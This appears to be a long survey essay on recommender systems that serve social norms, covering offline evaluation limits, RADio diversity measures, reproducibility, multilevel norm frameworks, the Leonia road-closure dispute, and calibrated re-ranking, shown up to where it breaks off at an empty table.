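Most research on recommenders doesn't observe whether anybody accepts a recommendation. According to Jannach and colleagues, the typical paper of the past 25 years proposes a new algorithm and tests the accuracy of its predictions offline on film or shopping data, with no people involved. They checked 65 papers on recommenders from the 2022 to 2024 meetings of SIGIR, a leading conference on information retrieval, and found no user studies.

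Netflix ran a million-dollar competition, the Netflix Prize, to improve its predictions, but never put the winning solution into production. In a later paper, it reported that success in offline experiments was often only weakly related to success in use.

In 2011, Xavier Amatriain criticised researchers for treating star ratings as if the steps between them were equal. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, a 2025 paper, revisits this criticism and argues that researchers have changed their measures but kept the same logic. They still reward a model for finding items that users found anyway, which is weak evidence of whether it could help users find better ones. Researchers also use few measures. In a review of research on evaluation itself, 32% of papers used a single measure and over 70% used three or fewer.

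The problem is worse for social goals, because a log of past choices doesn't show whether people would have chosen differently if given another recommendation. Suppose a log contains 100 night trips by people who own both a car and a bicycle, and they drove on 90 of them. A planner that always recommends the car matches 90% of these choices, and one that always recommends the bicycle matches 10%. If an app had suggested cycling, perhaps half of the drivers would have switched, taking 45 cars off the road, or perhaps none would have. The log is the same in both cases, so the bicycle planner scores 10% whether or not it would have made the streets quieter.

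Researchers can correct for some of this. If the old planner suggested cycling on a random tenth of trips, an analyst can use those trips to estimate how often people accept the suggestion, and give them ten times the weight. Off-policy evaluation uses this idea to estimate, from data an old system produced, how a new one would perform. But if the old planner never suggested cycling, there are no trips to reweight.

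Even a perfect estimate of whether users will accept a recommendation would not measure its effects on other people. In route recommendation, for example, trip logs do not record whether passing cars woke residents. The logs also describe only past traffic, so a short road that was fast because few drivers used it looks like an excellent recommendation for everyone, even though it would slow down if they all took it.

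According to Jannach and colleagues, offline tests can rule out very poor models and reveal characteristics of the recommended lists, such as their diversity. A newspaper can therefore use them to check, without involving readers, whether its lists give opposition parties a fair share of the space, but not whether anyone reads the articles about those parties or thinks differently afterwards.

### Items without the necessary attributes

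Checking a recommendation list against a norm requires data about the items, and most datasets lack it. A newspaper's log may contain headlines and clicks but not the political parties that each article mentions. Data on stakeholders other than users is even scarcer. Burke and colleagues note that typical datasets contain little or nothing about them, so it is hard to work out, for example, how revenue is spread among item providers.

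Existing research software offered little help with norm-aware recommenders. *Informfully Recommenders* compares eleven earlier frameworks for testing recommenders. Six included measures beyond accuracy, two could add missing attributes to a dataset, and none came with a norm-aware model.

The new framework adds the attributes automatically. For political news, it extracts the names in each article, looks them up in Wikidata to identify politicians and parties, and labels the parties as governing, opposition or other using a list the researcher supplies. Other components estimate how positive or negative an article is, how complex its language is, and which articles cover the same event. These labels can be wrong. Mentions are also a rough measure of viewpoint, because an article that attacks the opposition throughout would still count towards the opposition's share.

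### Measuring the distance between a list and a norm

With such labels, a newspaper can compare the mix of articles in a list with a reference mix. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, built a family of measures on this comparison. The starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If *P(x)* is the share of category *x* in the reference and *Q(x)* is its share in the recommended list, then

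*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P(x)* log₂ [*P(x)* / *Q(x)*]

where the sum runs over all categories. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical, and it grows as the list neglects categories that are common in the reference.

Suppose an editor wants equal space for the government and the opposition, so the reference is 0.5 for each. A reader gets four articles, three about the government and one about the opposition. The government's term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75), or −0.29, and the opposition's is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.50. The divergence is their sum, 0.21.

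KL divergence has two drawbacks as a measure of distance. Swapping the list and the reference changes the result, here to 0.19. And if the list contained nothing about the opposition, the formula would divide by zero, making the divergence infinite. Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two and averages the results. They take the square root, which gives a proper distance between 0 and 1. This distance is 0.22 for the list of four articles and would be 0.56 for a list without the opposition.

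The measures also take account of position, because readers are less likely to see items further down. The first article gets a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and the fourth ¼. Moving the one opposition article then makes a large difference:

| Position of the opposition article | Its weighted share | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 25% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
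| Fourth | 12% | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| First | 48% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

With the opposition article on top, the list almost meets the target, even though three of its four articles are about the government. That is reasonable if the weights correctly reflect how much readers concentrate on the top of the list. For a reader who looks at everything, the unweighted figure would be more accurate.

*RADio* applies this method to five properties of news recommendations:

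- **Calibration** compares the topics or complexity of a list with the user's own reading history.
- **Fragmentation** compares the lists of different users, to see whether they get the same news.
- **Activation** concerns how emotional the articles are.
- **Representation** concerns the mix of viewpoints.
- **Alternative voices** concerns the share of people from minority groups among those who express the views.

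A higher score means a greater distance, which can be good or bad. An extended version of *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) links the measures to four models of democracy. Under the liberal model, a newspaper leaves readers to decide what is best for them, so it can accept high fragmentation. Under the deliberative model, it aims for a shared debate, so it needs low fragmentation and equal space for different viewpoints. Under the critical model, it gives the most space to the viewpoints people hear least.

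The distance also doesn't show which side is overrepresented. In the example above, a list with three opposition articles and one government article would get the same unweighted score of 0.22. An editor who wants to correct an imbalance has to look at the shares themselves.

*RADio-* (2024) simplifies the original software, which was slow and hard to reuse because the data needed so much preparation. *Informfully Recommenders* also includes the five measures and uses them with more traditional ones to test algorithms on three news datasets. The table compares NRMS, a neural network that predicts clicks, with D-RDW, which aims for a target distribution. Political imbalance is a Gini coefficient, where 0 means all party categories get equal space. The target distribution has a coefficient of 0.25 because it reserves 40% of the list for articles that mention no party.

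| | Danish news | English news | German news |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS: accuracy (AUC) | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.552 |
| D-RDW: accuracy (AUC) | 0.554 | 0.511 | 0.550 |
| NRMS: political imbalance | 0.880 | 0.896 | 0.808 |
| D-RDW: political imbalance | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

D-RDW met its political target on all three datasets. It was also about as accurate as the neural network on the Danish and German data, but on the English data it was hardly more accurate than guessing. The Danish and German results may overstate how well D-RDW compares, because the researchers did not tune the neural networks for these datasets.

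The tests have other limits. The researchers also tried re-ranking, which reorders a list that a recommender has already produced, but they did not measure the accuracy of the re-ranked lists, so the effect on how well the lists suit readers is unknown. They switched off the position weights, so an opposition article in twentieth place counted as much as one at the top. They also treat the greatest possible distance between a list and the pool of articles as the ideal for representation, but a newspaper that wants its lists to reflect the pool would aim for a distance of zero.

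### Results that change or fail to replicate

Even when researchers agree on a measure, the result can depend on when they apply it. *Time Replication of Time Dependent Eval* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how accuracy changes as a dataset grows, then added five datasets and three algorithms. The ranking of the algorithms changed considerably over time, especially early on, and no algorithm was best everywhere. A test at a single point in time could therefore favor a different algorithm from one a few months later. Progress on social goals often takes even longer to measure. Jannach and colleagues note that the effects of a health recommender may take weeks to appear, and those of a learning system an academic year.

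Other results depend on mistakes. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) found test data leaking into the training data and code that did not match the published description. It could not confirm the claims of most of the papers it examined. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) tested five recent models that try to infer what a user intends to do. The published results of two could not be reproduced, and at least one traditional method consistently beat each of the five. Jannach and colleagues blame much of this "phantom progress" on researchers who carefully tune their own model but not the ones they compare it with.

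These studies concern accuracy, but research on multiple goals has similar problems. KInIT reports on the HERMES project page that the replicability of multistakeholder recommender research is poor. The finding comes from a short paper by three KInIT researchers, *Open Artifacts, Closed Research* (Gavornik, Marcincinova and Havrila, 2026). *Open Artifacts, Closed Research* distinguishes reproducing a study, by rerunning its code and data, from replicating it, by rebuilding the method independently. It traces five publications from 2020 to 2025 in which later researchers reused earlier code and evaluation methods. Logical and programming errors spread along with the code. Because the papers shared these errors, they agreed with one another, and the agreement looked like independent confirmation.

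The headline on the project page is broader than this evidence supports. Five connected papers cannot show how common the problem is, and Gavornik and colleagues do not list the errors or say how much each result would change without them. The papers also deal with multiple objectives, such as accuracy and diversity, rather than multiple stakeholders. Still, the mechanism is plausible, which suggests that sharing code may not be enough.

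The main conference on recommender systems has had a reproducibility track since 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) analysed the papers from the track's first six years and found that transparency and documentation had improved. However, most of the studies used the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field, and many extended earlier experiments with new models or measures instead of strictly repeating them.

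### Asking more people, for longer

Even with better software, researchers would still have to decide what to measure. Burke and colleagues propose multistakeholder evaluation, which judges recommendations from the point of view of several groups. It has four stages: identify the stakeholders, find out their values and goals, choose measures and, if necessary, combine them into an overall score. Burke and colleagues expect evaluators to go back and forth between the stages, for instance when interviews reveal a group they had overlooked.

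In the journey example, the traveller is the consumer and the app's operator is the system stakeholder. Residents along the route are downstream stakeholders, because the traveller's choice affects them, and the local authority is a third party. Interviews might show that the residents value undisturbed sleep. The evaluators could turn this into a goal of fewer cars after 10 pm and count the cars each night. They would then ask residents whether the count matches their experience, since one motorcycle at 3 am may disturb them more than twenty cars at 10:15 pm.

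Suppose one planner satisfies 80% of travellers and results in 100 car trips a night, while another satisfies 75% and results in 60. A limit of 70 trips would rule out the first planner, while a weighted sum could favour either, depending on the weights. Averages can also hide uneven effects, so Burke and colleagues recommend looking at subgroups too. For example, the second planner might have moved all of the remaining 60 trips onto one street.

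The approach is still mostly a plan. The music, education and recruitment examples in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* are all hypothetical. Burke and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners reported little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. They leave open who should have the final say when stakeholders disagree.

Jannach and colleagues argue that many social goals require long studies with people, in collaboration with experts from other fields. They concede that such work is slow and that critics may consider each study too narrow to generalise. Reviewers used to datasets with thousands of users may also reject a study for having too few participants. Platforms for such experiments exist, including Informfully's research platform and POPROX, but *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* notes that researchers have yet to adopt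 them consistently. Some teams have nevertheless tested social outcomes directly by re-ranking people's real feeds.

Studies with people can still miss a social effect if they compare the wrong groups. Suppose half of the people on a street, chosen at random, get a planner that encourages cycling at night, and the rest keep their old one. If the planner works, everyone on the street sleeps better, including those who kept the old one. Researchers comparing the two halves would find no difference in sleep and might conclude that the planner had failed. To detect the benefit, they would have to randomise whole neighbourhoods, which requires many more participants and a city's cooperation.

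## How can the norms of individuals, groups and whole communities be combined?

To test whether a journey planner makes a street quieter, researchers must first give it a norm about quiet in a form it can process and a way to weigh that norm against the traveller's wishes and the city's aims. They have made more progress on writing norms in such a form than on combining them.

### Writing a norm for a machine

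López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, set out to describe every kind of norm with one model. It has seven components, the same ones that Taylor and colleagues list. Here they are for the night-noise norm, with invented details:

| Component | Meaning | Night-noise norm |
|---|---|---|
| Normative goals | What people must bring about or avoid | No private car drives through the neighbourhood |
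| Addressees | Who must comply | Drivers |
| Beneficiaries | Who gains | Residents |
| Context | When and where the norm applies | Residential streets, 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Exceptions | When nobody may punish a breach | Medical emergencies |
| Rewards | What follows compliance | None |
| Punishments | What follows a breach | None |

A program can check such a record for mistakes. The goals, addressees and context must not be empty, because a norm has to require something of somebody in some situation. The city's air target applies at all hours, but its record still needs a context, such as "within the city limits". The context and the exceptions must not share an entry, so a council could not restrict the norm to nights and then exempt nights. Similarly, the same entry must not appear as both a reward and a punishment.

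The record does not specify when a community has fulfilled a norm. López y López and colleagues point out that a small group might require everyone to comply, while a larger society might require only a certain proportion. They therefore define fulfilment separately for each addressee. For noise norms, even a high proportion may not be enough, since one loud car can wake a whole street.

Punishments also require other people to carry them out. If students must pay for their accommodation, the university needs another norm for what hall managers must do when a student refuses. López y López and colleagues call this an enforcement norm. Its context is the breach of the original norm, and its goals include the punishment. If the council wanted to fine night drivers, it would need an enforcement norm for traffic wardens that applied whenever a car drove through after 22:00.

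The four kinds of norm in the 2019 paper all fit this model. A community could use any of them to protect the same street:

| Kind | Possible form of the night-noise norm | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The council requires through traffic to take the ring road | A fine |
| Prohibition | The council bans through traffic from the neighbourhood | A fine |
| Social commitment | A delivery firm agrees to stop its night runs in return for a loading bay | The loading bay |
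| Social code | Neighbours expect drivers to stay away | Sympathy with the residents |

A planner could treat the council's rules as hard constraints and the social code as a soft one. The commitment binds only the delivery firm, so the planner should apply it only to that firm and delete it when the agreement ends.

### The 2019 architecture

Taylor and colleagues' design starts with goals and norms from three levels and ends with a recommendation that the user can accept or refuse. It has these parts:

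- **Goals, norms and preferences.** Individuals supply their goals and preferences. Groups, such as a neighbourhood, supply goals and norms, and so does the system as a whole, such as a city. Together these produce the hard constraints, soft constraints, social aims and personal preferences that the recommender has to consider.
- **The recommendation mechanism.** This component finds options that satisfy the constraints and ranks them, with the aim of making the result as acceptable as possible at every level.
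- **The rationale and incentive generator.** This component explains the recommendation, including its benefits and drawbacks for the user and for society, and may add an incentive such as a voucher.
- **Context data, historical data and feedback.** Context data could include the time of day. Historical data and feedback let the system learn how people respond to its recommendations, rationales and incentives, and adapt to each user.

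The levels can overlap. A city's services consist largely of the services in its boroughs, yet the city's goals may compete with those of a single borough. Taylor and colleagues therefore call for a language for stating each level's constraints, preferences and norms, but they do not supply one.

### Scoring the journey

The paper also gives no formula for the ranking. For options that meet the hard constraints, the scoring in the earlier car and bicycle example follows a simple one:

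score(*i*) = *u*(*i*) − *n*(*i*) − *c*(*i*)

Here *u*(*i*) is the user's score for option *i*, *n*(*i*) is the neighbourhood's penalty and *c*(*i*) is the city's.

The following figures are illustrative and replace the simpler ones used earlier. The user still has 30 minutes and can now also take a bus, which takes 34 minutes. The user scores the car 0.9 and the bicycle 0.55. The neighbourhood subtracts 0.3 from the car's score after 22:00, and the city subtracts 0.2 from it at all times.

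| | User's own score | Day | Night | Night, without the city's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.9 | **0.7** | 0.4 | **0.6** |
| Bicycle | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.55 |
| Bus | Too slow | – | – | – |

The planner recommends the car by day and the bicycle at night. Neither penalty alone would outweigh the user's 0.35 preference for the car, so with only the neighbourhood's norm, the planner would still send the user through the neighbourhood by car at night.

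Adding penalties can count the same harm twice. Perhaps 0.2 of the residents' 0.3 penalty reflects an objection to exhaust fumes, which the city's penalty already covers. Without the duplication, the car would score 0.6 at night and rank first.

The bus example shows that the choice between a hard and a soft constraint can change how the options rank. Suppose the user would give a punctual bus 0.7, and neither the neighbourhood nor the city objects to it. If the user accepted late arrival with a penalty of 0.03 per minute, the bus would score 0.58 and beat the bicycle at night. A hard limit on arrival time would instead exclude the bus before it was scored.

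The planner also has to check the context for the time when the driver will reach the neighbourhood. A driver who leaves at 21:45 and arrives at 22:05 breaks the norm, even though it did not apply when the planner made the recommendation.

Taylor and colleagues add that the ranking should favour recommendations that people are likely to accept and carry out. This criterion alone would often favour the car, since the user prefers it. But a suggestion can be worth making even if the user will probably refuse it. Suppose the user accepts 30% of suggestions to cycle at night and otherwise drives. Suggesting the bicycle then gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.445, compared with 0.4 for suggesting the car. This assumes that a refused suggestion has no lasting effect, but the user may get annoyed and delete the app.

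### From five residents to one penalty

The neighbourhood's penalty of 0.3 is a single number representing the views of many people, who may disagree. Research on group recommenders, which choose a film or a holiday for several people at once, offers ways to combine such views. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (2024) mentions voting methods and "least misery" methods, the latter of which protect the least satisfied member.

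Suppose five residents each say how much the planner should subtract for a car that passes at night. Three say 0.1, one says 0.4, and one, who sleeps next to the road, says 0.8.

| Rule | Neighbourhood's penalty | Car's score at night | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | Bicycle |
| Majority's answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | Car |
| Worst-affected resident | 0.8 | −0.1 | Bicycle |

The neighbourhood's internal rule can determine the recommendation before the city's norms are considered. A rule based on the worst-affected resident also lets one person block almost any car journey, and gives that person a reason to exaggerate how badly they are affected.

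Taylor and colleagues object that group recommenders consider only the group's members and ignore the rest of their society. A group of friends might agree on a route that suits all of them but wakes the people who live along it. The 2019 architecture needs the group methods, but must apply them to people who never asked for a recommendation.

### Weighing a level or letting it overrule

In the scored example, each level adds a number and the highest total wins. But Taylor and colleagues note that members of one layer of a community can sometimes overrule decisions made in another. Adding scores doesn't capture this well, because a national government that overrules a local council usually blocks the council's choice outright instead of slightly lowering its score.

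If the city could overrule the user, it might turn its air target into a ban on short car trips. The planner would then recommend the bicycle by day as well as at night. Weights and bans also treat unusual users differently. If the user injures a knee and now scores the bicycle only 0.2, the planner with weights recommends the car even at night, by 0.4 to 0.2, while the planner with a ban still recommends the bicycle unless the ban exempts people with such injuries.

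Weights handle unforeseen cases better than letting one level overrule another, but they let a strong enough preference outweigh any protection, including one that keeps lorries away from a school gate. A city might therefore overrule lower levels on a few matters, such as safety, and use weights for the rest.

It is also unclear whether the higher level should always take precedence. *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes two earlier approaches. Boella and van der Torre let a permission from a higher authority override a prohibition from a lower one, while Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira give priority to the norm for the more specific situation. Suppose a city permits driving on all public roads, but a neighbourhood bans it on its own streets at night. A planner using the first approach would allow driving there at night, and one using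 the second would not.

Conflicts between neighbouring communities, such as when one district pushes its traffic into the next, are harder to resolve with either weights or ranks. Suppose 300 cars a night drive past 200 homes in Eastside. Eastside adopts a noise norm, so the planner diverts the cars through Westside, where they pass 500 homes. The planner has complied with every norm in its records, but the traffic now keeps more people awake.

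If Westside adopts an identical norm, the two penalties cancel out and the planner returns to the fastest route, through Eastside. If each penalty depends on the number of homes in the district, Westside's is larger, so the cars still go through Eastside. In both cases, Eastside's residents gain nothing from their norm, and neither district can solve the problem alone. The city could divide the traffic between the districts or try to reduce it, but it would first need a rule about what districts may do to each other.

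### A town that closed its streets

A dispute in Leonia, New Jersey, a borough near the George Washington Bridge, involved most of these problems. Navigation apps were sending commuters through the borough's side streets. Olohan reports in *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'* that in January 2018 the borough closed 60 streets to non-residents from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail.

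A local official told the Butler Eagle that Waze, one of the apps, had been very cooperative and had changed its routes to reflect the closures. A commercial journey planner had thus adopted a small community's norm as a hard constraint.

The norm seemed to work for its beneficiaries. The mayor said far fewer cars were backing up on the town's streets, WNYC reported in *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'*. But local businesses complained that the rules were scaring away customers. Officials in neighbouring Englewood objected that Leonia was keeping its streets closed even after the state attorney general's office called the closures legally invalid.

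In August a court agreed with the state. Bariso (2018), the judge in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, reasoned that the closures affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and so needed approval from the state's transportation commissioner, which Leonia did not have. New Jersey defines an impact on a state highway to include any traffic rule within 500 feet of one, as well as rules further away that cause a queue reaching that zone. Leonia argued that most of its closed streets had no effect on Grand Avenue and that the court should strike down only the rest, but the judge declared all the ordinances void.

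The borough then passed new ordinances, with separate ones for streets that meet state roads and streets that don't, and the state objected again. Leonia won an appeal in March 2020 because the transportation department had not investigated adequately, according to CBS New York's *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*. In October the commissioner investigated and rejected the ordinances again because they were not "in the interest of safety and the expedition of traffic on the public highways", as quoted by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division.

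The case suggests that, besides the seven components, a journey planner would need to record who issued a norm, whether that body had the authority to issue it, and whether a court has since struck it down. Between January and August, a planner that followed Leonia's rules kept drivers off streets they turned out to be free to use, while one that ignored the rules would have exposed them to a $200 penalty.

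A town can also influence an app without banning anyone. *POTs* (2018) models a town's roads as a network and looks for changes that make every route through it slower than the highway while disrupting residents as little as possible. The model assumes that Waze sends drivers through the town whenever this is quicker. If the highway takes 20 minutes and the shortcut takes 17, the town has to add at least three minutes to the shortcut, perhaps by lowering speed limits. This slows residents too, and the method doesn't help the next town along the highway.

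### Checking rules against higher rules

Leonia learned that its closures conflicted with state law only after it had put up the signs. King and colleagues built software that could detect such conflicts before a rule takes effect. A lower authority could use it to avoid penalties, and a higher authority could use it to review the rules that lower authorities make.

The software has to reason about norms that govern other norms. For example, an ordinary norm might oblige a phone company to store data, and a higher-order norm might prohibit a government from imposing that obligation. Norms at different levels also use different vocabularies. A human rights charter may require "fairness", while a national law specifies a number of months. King and colleagues connect the two with rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", an idea from the philosopher John Searle. In his classic example,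 a certain piece of paper counts as money within a certain society.

Their test case has three levels. In 2006 a European Union directive required member states to make communications companies store metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call, for between 6 and 24 months. The United Kingdom implemented it in 2009 and set the period at 13 months. Both the directive and the UK's implementation had to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids unfair processing of personal data.

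Checking the British rules against the directive is fairly simple, since 13 months lies between 6 and 24. To compare the directive with the charter, the software has to translate the directive's terms into the charter's:

1. The directive requires states to oblige companies to store metadata.
2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data.
3. Storing personal data counts as processing it without consent, if the person has not consented.
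4. An obligation to process data without consent counts as unfair processing.
5. The charter prohibits unfair processing, so the directive violates it.

The British rules therefore complied with a directive that itself broke the charter. A rule can comply with the one directly above it even when that higher rule is invalid.

Whether the directive violates the charter also depends on context. King and colleagues ran the software on an invented series of events involving a phone user called Ada. Once Ada consented to her data being stored, the directive no longer violated the charter's ban on unfair processing, but it still violated other parts, including the protection of privacy. Another violation disappeared after a regulator banned storage outside the EU, because an independent European authority could then supervise the data.

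The software reaches the same conclusion as the European Court of Justice, which annulled the directive in 2014. But the researchers wrote the "counts as" rules themselves, based on the court's interpretation, so the agreement shows that the software can draw the right conclusions from an interpretation, not that it could have predicted the ruling. People disagreed about this kind of interpretation in Leonia, where the question was whether closing a side street counts as an impact on a state highway.

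King and colleagues also proved that the software gives exactly the answers that their formal definition of compliance requires. Calculating these answers can take a lot of computation. The program grows exponentially as norms about norms become more deeply nested. The number of possible histories also rises steeply if the user leaves some events open. With 20 possible events and five unspecified steps, there are 20⁵ (3.2 million) histories.

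The method could handle part of the dispute between Eastside and Westside. The city could prohibit districts from imposing rules that divert traffic into other districts. It could add that a ban on through traffic counts as diverting traffic if the only other route runs through another district. Eastside's norm would then fail the check. If the city later built a bypass, the norm would pass without rewording.

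However, the check only determines whether a norm complies. It cannot allow diverting ten cars but rule out diverting 300 unless someone writes a threshold into the rules. A journey planner could use the check to remove invalid norms, then use weights to rank the options under the remaining norms.

### What exists so far

Nobody seems to have built the whole 2019 architecture since, and Taylor and colleagues describe most of its components only by what they should achieve. Most importantly, they don't explain where the weights come from. They want designers to find out what each party's goals are, but even a complete list of goals would not determine whether the neighbourhood's penalty should be 0.3 or 0.1. In the scored example, the bicycle wins at night as long as the two penalties add up to more than 0.35. They add up to 0.5, so both could be cut by almost 30% without changing the recommendation.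 Other journeys will have closer scores, and the recommendations for those will depend on whoever sets the weights.

The design also has no separate level for the company that runs the recommender. *The Future of Research on Social Technologies* (2024), a workshop report, divides the governance of online platforms into community, corporate and regulatory layers. It notes that corporations run most platforms, and that communities under corporate policies may lack the power to make or enforce their own rules. Leonia's norm reached drivers' phones because Waze agreed to cooperate.

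Parts of the architecture already exist, as navigation services treat some public rules as hard constraints. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports that their routes in Italian cities account for limited-traffic zones and Milan's low-emission zone. This is the simplest case, in which an authority has marked an area on a map and banned certain vehicles from it.

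Softer goals have proved more difficult. The same study simulated TomTom's eco-routing, which offers drivers a greener route, and found that it concentrated traffic much as ordinary navigation does. Each driver gets a greener route, but nobody coordinates the routes. In the architecture, eco-routing changes the individual's preferences but adds nothing at the system level. The researchers suggest comparing actual traffic with a simulation without navigation services. A city could then see, for example, whether the apps increase traffic near schools and hospitals, and ask the providers to correct it.

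Tourism is a more promising field for coordination. *Recommender Systems for Sustainability* (2024) describes recommenders that plan round trips for groups while preventing too many visitors from reaching the same sight at once, because crowds can cause pollution and frighten animals. It also discusses recommenders for city planners, which treat the city as the user, look for similar cities and suggest measures that those cities have already taken.

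Individuals rarely write down their own norms. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, propose predicting them from similar users. Their example is privacy on AI assistants, where people tend to accept the default settings because constant questions annoy them. The system would predict a number for how much a user favours an action. A strongly negative number would become a prohibition, a strongly positive one an obligation, and anything in between would produce no norm. On a scale from −1 to 1 with a threshold of 0.7, a prediction of −0.9 for sharing one's location would stop the assistant from sharing it. If the prediction were −0.2, the assistant would have to ask.

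Serramia and colleagues would also require a minimum level of confidence and ask the user in sensitive situations. They have not tested the idea. It suits norms that govern a person's own device better than norms that protect other people, because a street full of drivers who don't mind noise would produce no norm against noise.

Communities also need a way to change their norms. *PolicyKit* (2020) presents software that lets online communities write their own rules in two layers. Platform policies govern everyday actions. For example, a policy might block posts that contain swear words. The constitution governs changes to the policies and appointments to new roles. A journey planner could use the same division, with one set of rules for night driving and another for how residents may amend them.

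Even with such a procedure, a community has to notice when a norm no longer fits. If most cars became electric and quiet, the planner would keep subtracting 0.3 for noise until somebody changed the record. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, write that no framework yet combines formal norms with the values of the people who live under them. Existing measures mostly count how many people comply, so they don't show whether people agree with the norm or fear the punishment.

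Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures of the mismatch between norms and values for individuals, groups and whole systems. They suggest looking for repeated breaches and open challenges to a norm, since a single breach may mean nothing. A community may lose people's trust if it revises its norms too slowly, and people may be unable to coordinate if it revises them too quickly. Among other questions, they leave for future research how large a mismatch should become, and how long it should last, before a community changes a norm.

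## Where in the ranking process does a social goal take effect?

The journey planner in the previous section scored each option for the user and then subtracted penalties for noise and air pollution. A designer could also account for these harms earlier, by changing the planner's training data or training objective. Heitz classifies norm-aware recommenders by the stage at which the designer intervenes. People who disagree about whether a system's norms are good can still check its class by reading the code.

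### Four places for a norm

Heitz rates each place by how much it can change the recommendations and how easy it is to implement:

| Where the norm acts | Power to change the list | Ease | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | High | Medium to difficult | Depends on data from outside the recommender |
| The model's objective | High | Difficult | Requires full access to the system |
| Re-ranking | Low | Medium | Requires a large enough pool of candidates |
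| Evaluation | None | Easy | Only assesses the result |

The ratings are Heitz's judgements and do not come from an experiment.

Suppose the planner learns from the log in the earlier example, with 90 night trips by car and 10 by bicycle. A designer could count each bicycle trip nine times, so that both kinds have equal weight in the training data. Everything the model learns then depends on the altered data, so the effect can be large, but it is hard to predict for any one user. The model may still learn that a particular person always drives. If the log contained no bicycle trips, somebody would have to collect some. *Informfully Recommenders* includes tools for this stage, for example to give political parties equal shares of the training data. Its developers offer them mainly for testing how a model reacts to different data.

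Designers can also build a norm into the objective a model is trained on. Models learn by minimising a loss, which usually measures how wrong their predictions are. A designer can add a second term that measures the distance from a social goal, and the model can then learn to satisfy both aims together. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes a model whose loss also depends on how far the mix of its recommendations departs from the mix in the user's history. But the engineers need access to the whole system, and they have to retrain it whenever the goal changes, even if the council only moves the start of quiet hours from 22:00 to 23:00.

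The penalties in the journey example are a form of re-ranking. They work with any model that produces scores, and changing the hour takes one edit. But re-ranking can only reorder the items the model returns. If the model returns ten driving routes, no penalty can add the bicycle to the list. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that researchers most often re-rank a model's top 100 items. A larger pool makes it easier to reach the social goal but includes items that suit the user less.

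"Low" may be too pessimistic a rating for re-ranking. In the Danish news test described earlier, re-ranking cut the political imbalance of the NRMS network's lists from 0.880 to 0.250. D-RDW, which has the target built into the model, also scored 0.250. D-RDW's lists were much more similar from reader to reader (a fragmentation of 0.394, against 0.608 for the re-ranked network), but a related algorithm without any target scored 0.443, so most of that difference probably comes from the type of algorithm.

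By the evaluation stage, the recommender has already chosen the list. If a newspaper measures its political balance every week but doesn't change its algorithm, readers see the same recommendations they would have seen without the measurement. An editor may respond to a bad score by changing the system, but the norm then takes effect at one of the other stages.

A later stage can also undo the effect of an earlier one. For example, a site might balance its list politically and then reorder it by advertising revenue. Heitz's classification has subclasses for systems that mix normative and other re-ranking steps, but they don't specify which step takes priority.

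### Calibrating a list to a target mix

Re-ranking towards a target distribution mostly follows a method from Netflix, described in *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018). Steck gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the recommender knows nothing else, it will be right 70% of the time by always predicting romance, but only 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time by predicting romance and action in proportion to the user's history. So a system trained for accuracy recommends only romance to this user.

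Knowing more about each film may not help. In the MovieLens film ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so they are more likely to watch the tenth romance film than the top action film, and all ten recommendations are romance films.

Steck's remedy, which later researchers call CaliRec, looks for the list that maximises

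(1 − *λ*) × (sum of predicted scores) − *λ* × (divergence of the list from the target)

where the divergence is the KL divergence introduced earlier, with a little smoothing to keep it finite. At *λ* = 0 the list stays as it was, and a higher *λ* gives the target more influence. There are far too many possible lists to compare, so the algorithm fills one place at a time, each time adding the item that gives the best result together with those already chosen.

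Suppose the target is half news and half entertainment, and a reader's scores are 0.5 and 0.3 for two entertainment items and 0.2 for a news item. The item with 0.5 goes first. Placing the other entertainment item second would add 0.1 more to the total score than placing the news item there, but the list would have no news, and its divergence from the target would be about 2 (using natural logarithms). With the news item second, the divergence is zero, so the news item takes that place when *λ* exceeds about 0.05.

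In Steck's version, the target is the mix of genres in the user's history, so the method protects their minor interests. If an editor sets the target instead, the same algorithm serves a social goal. Steck also suggests averaging the user's mix with another distribution to bring in unfamiliar genres. If a reader's history is 10% news and an editor wants 50%, equal weights would give a target of 30%.

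### What a target costs in accuracy

Steck tested the method on MovieLens. Some films that users had watched were hidden from the system, and recall is the share of these that appear among its ten recommendations.

| *λ* | Recall | Divergence from the user's own mix |
|---|---|---|
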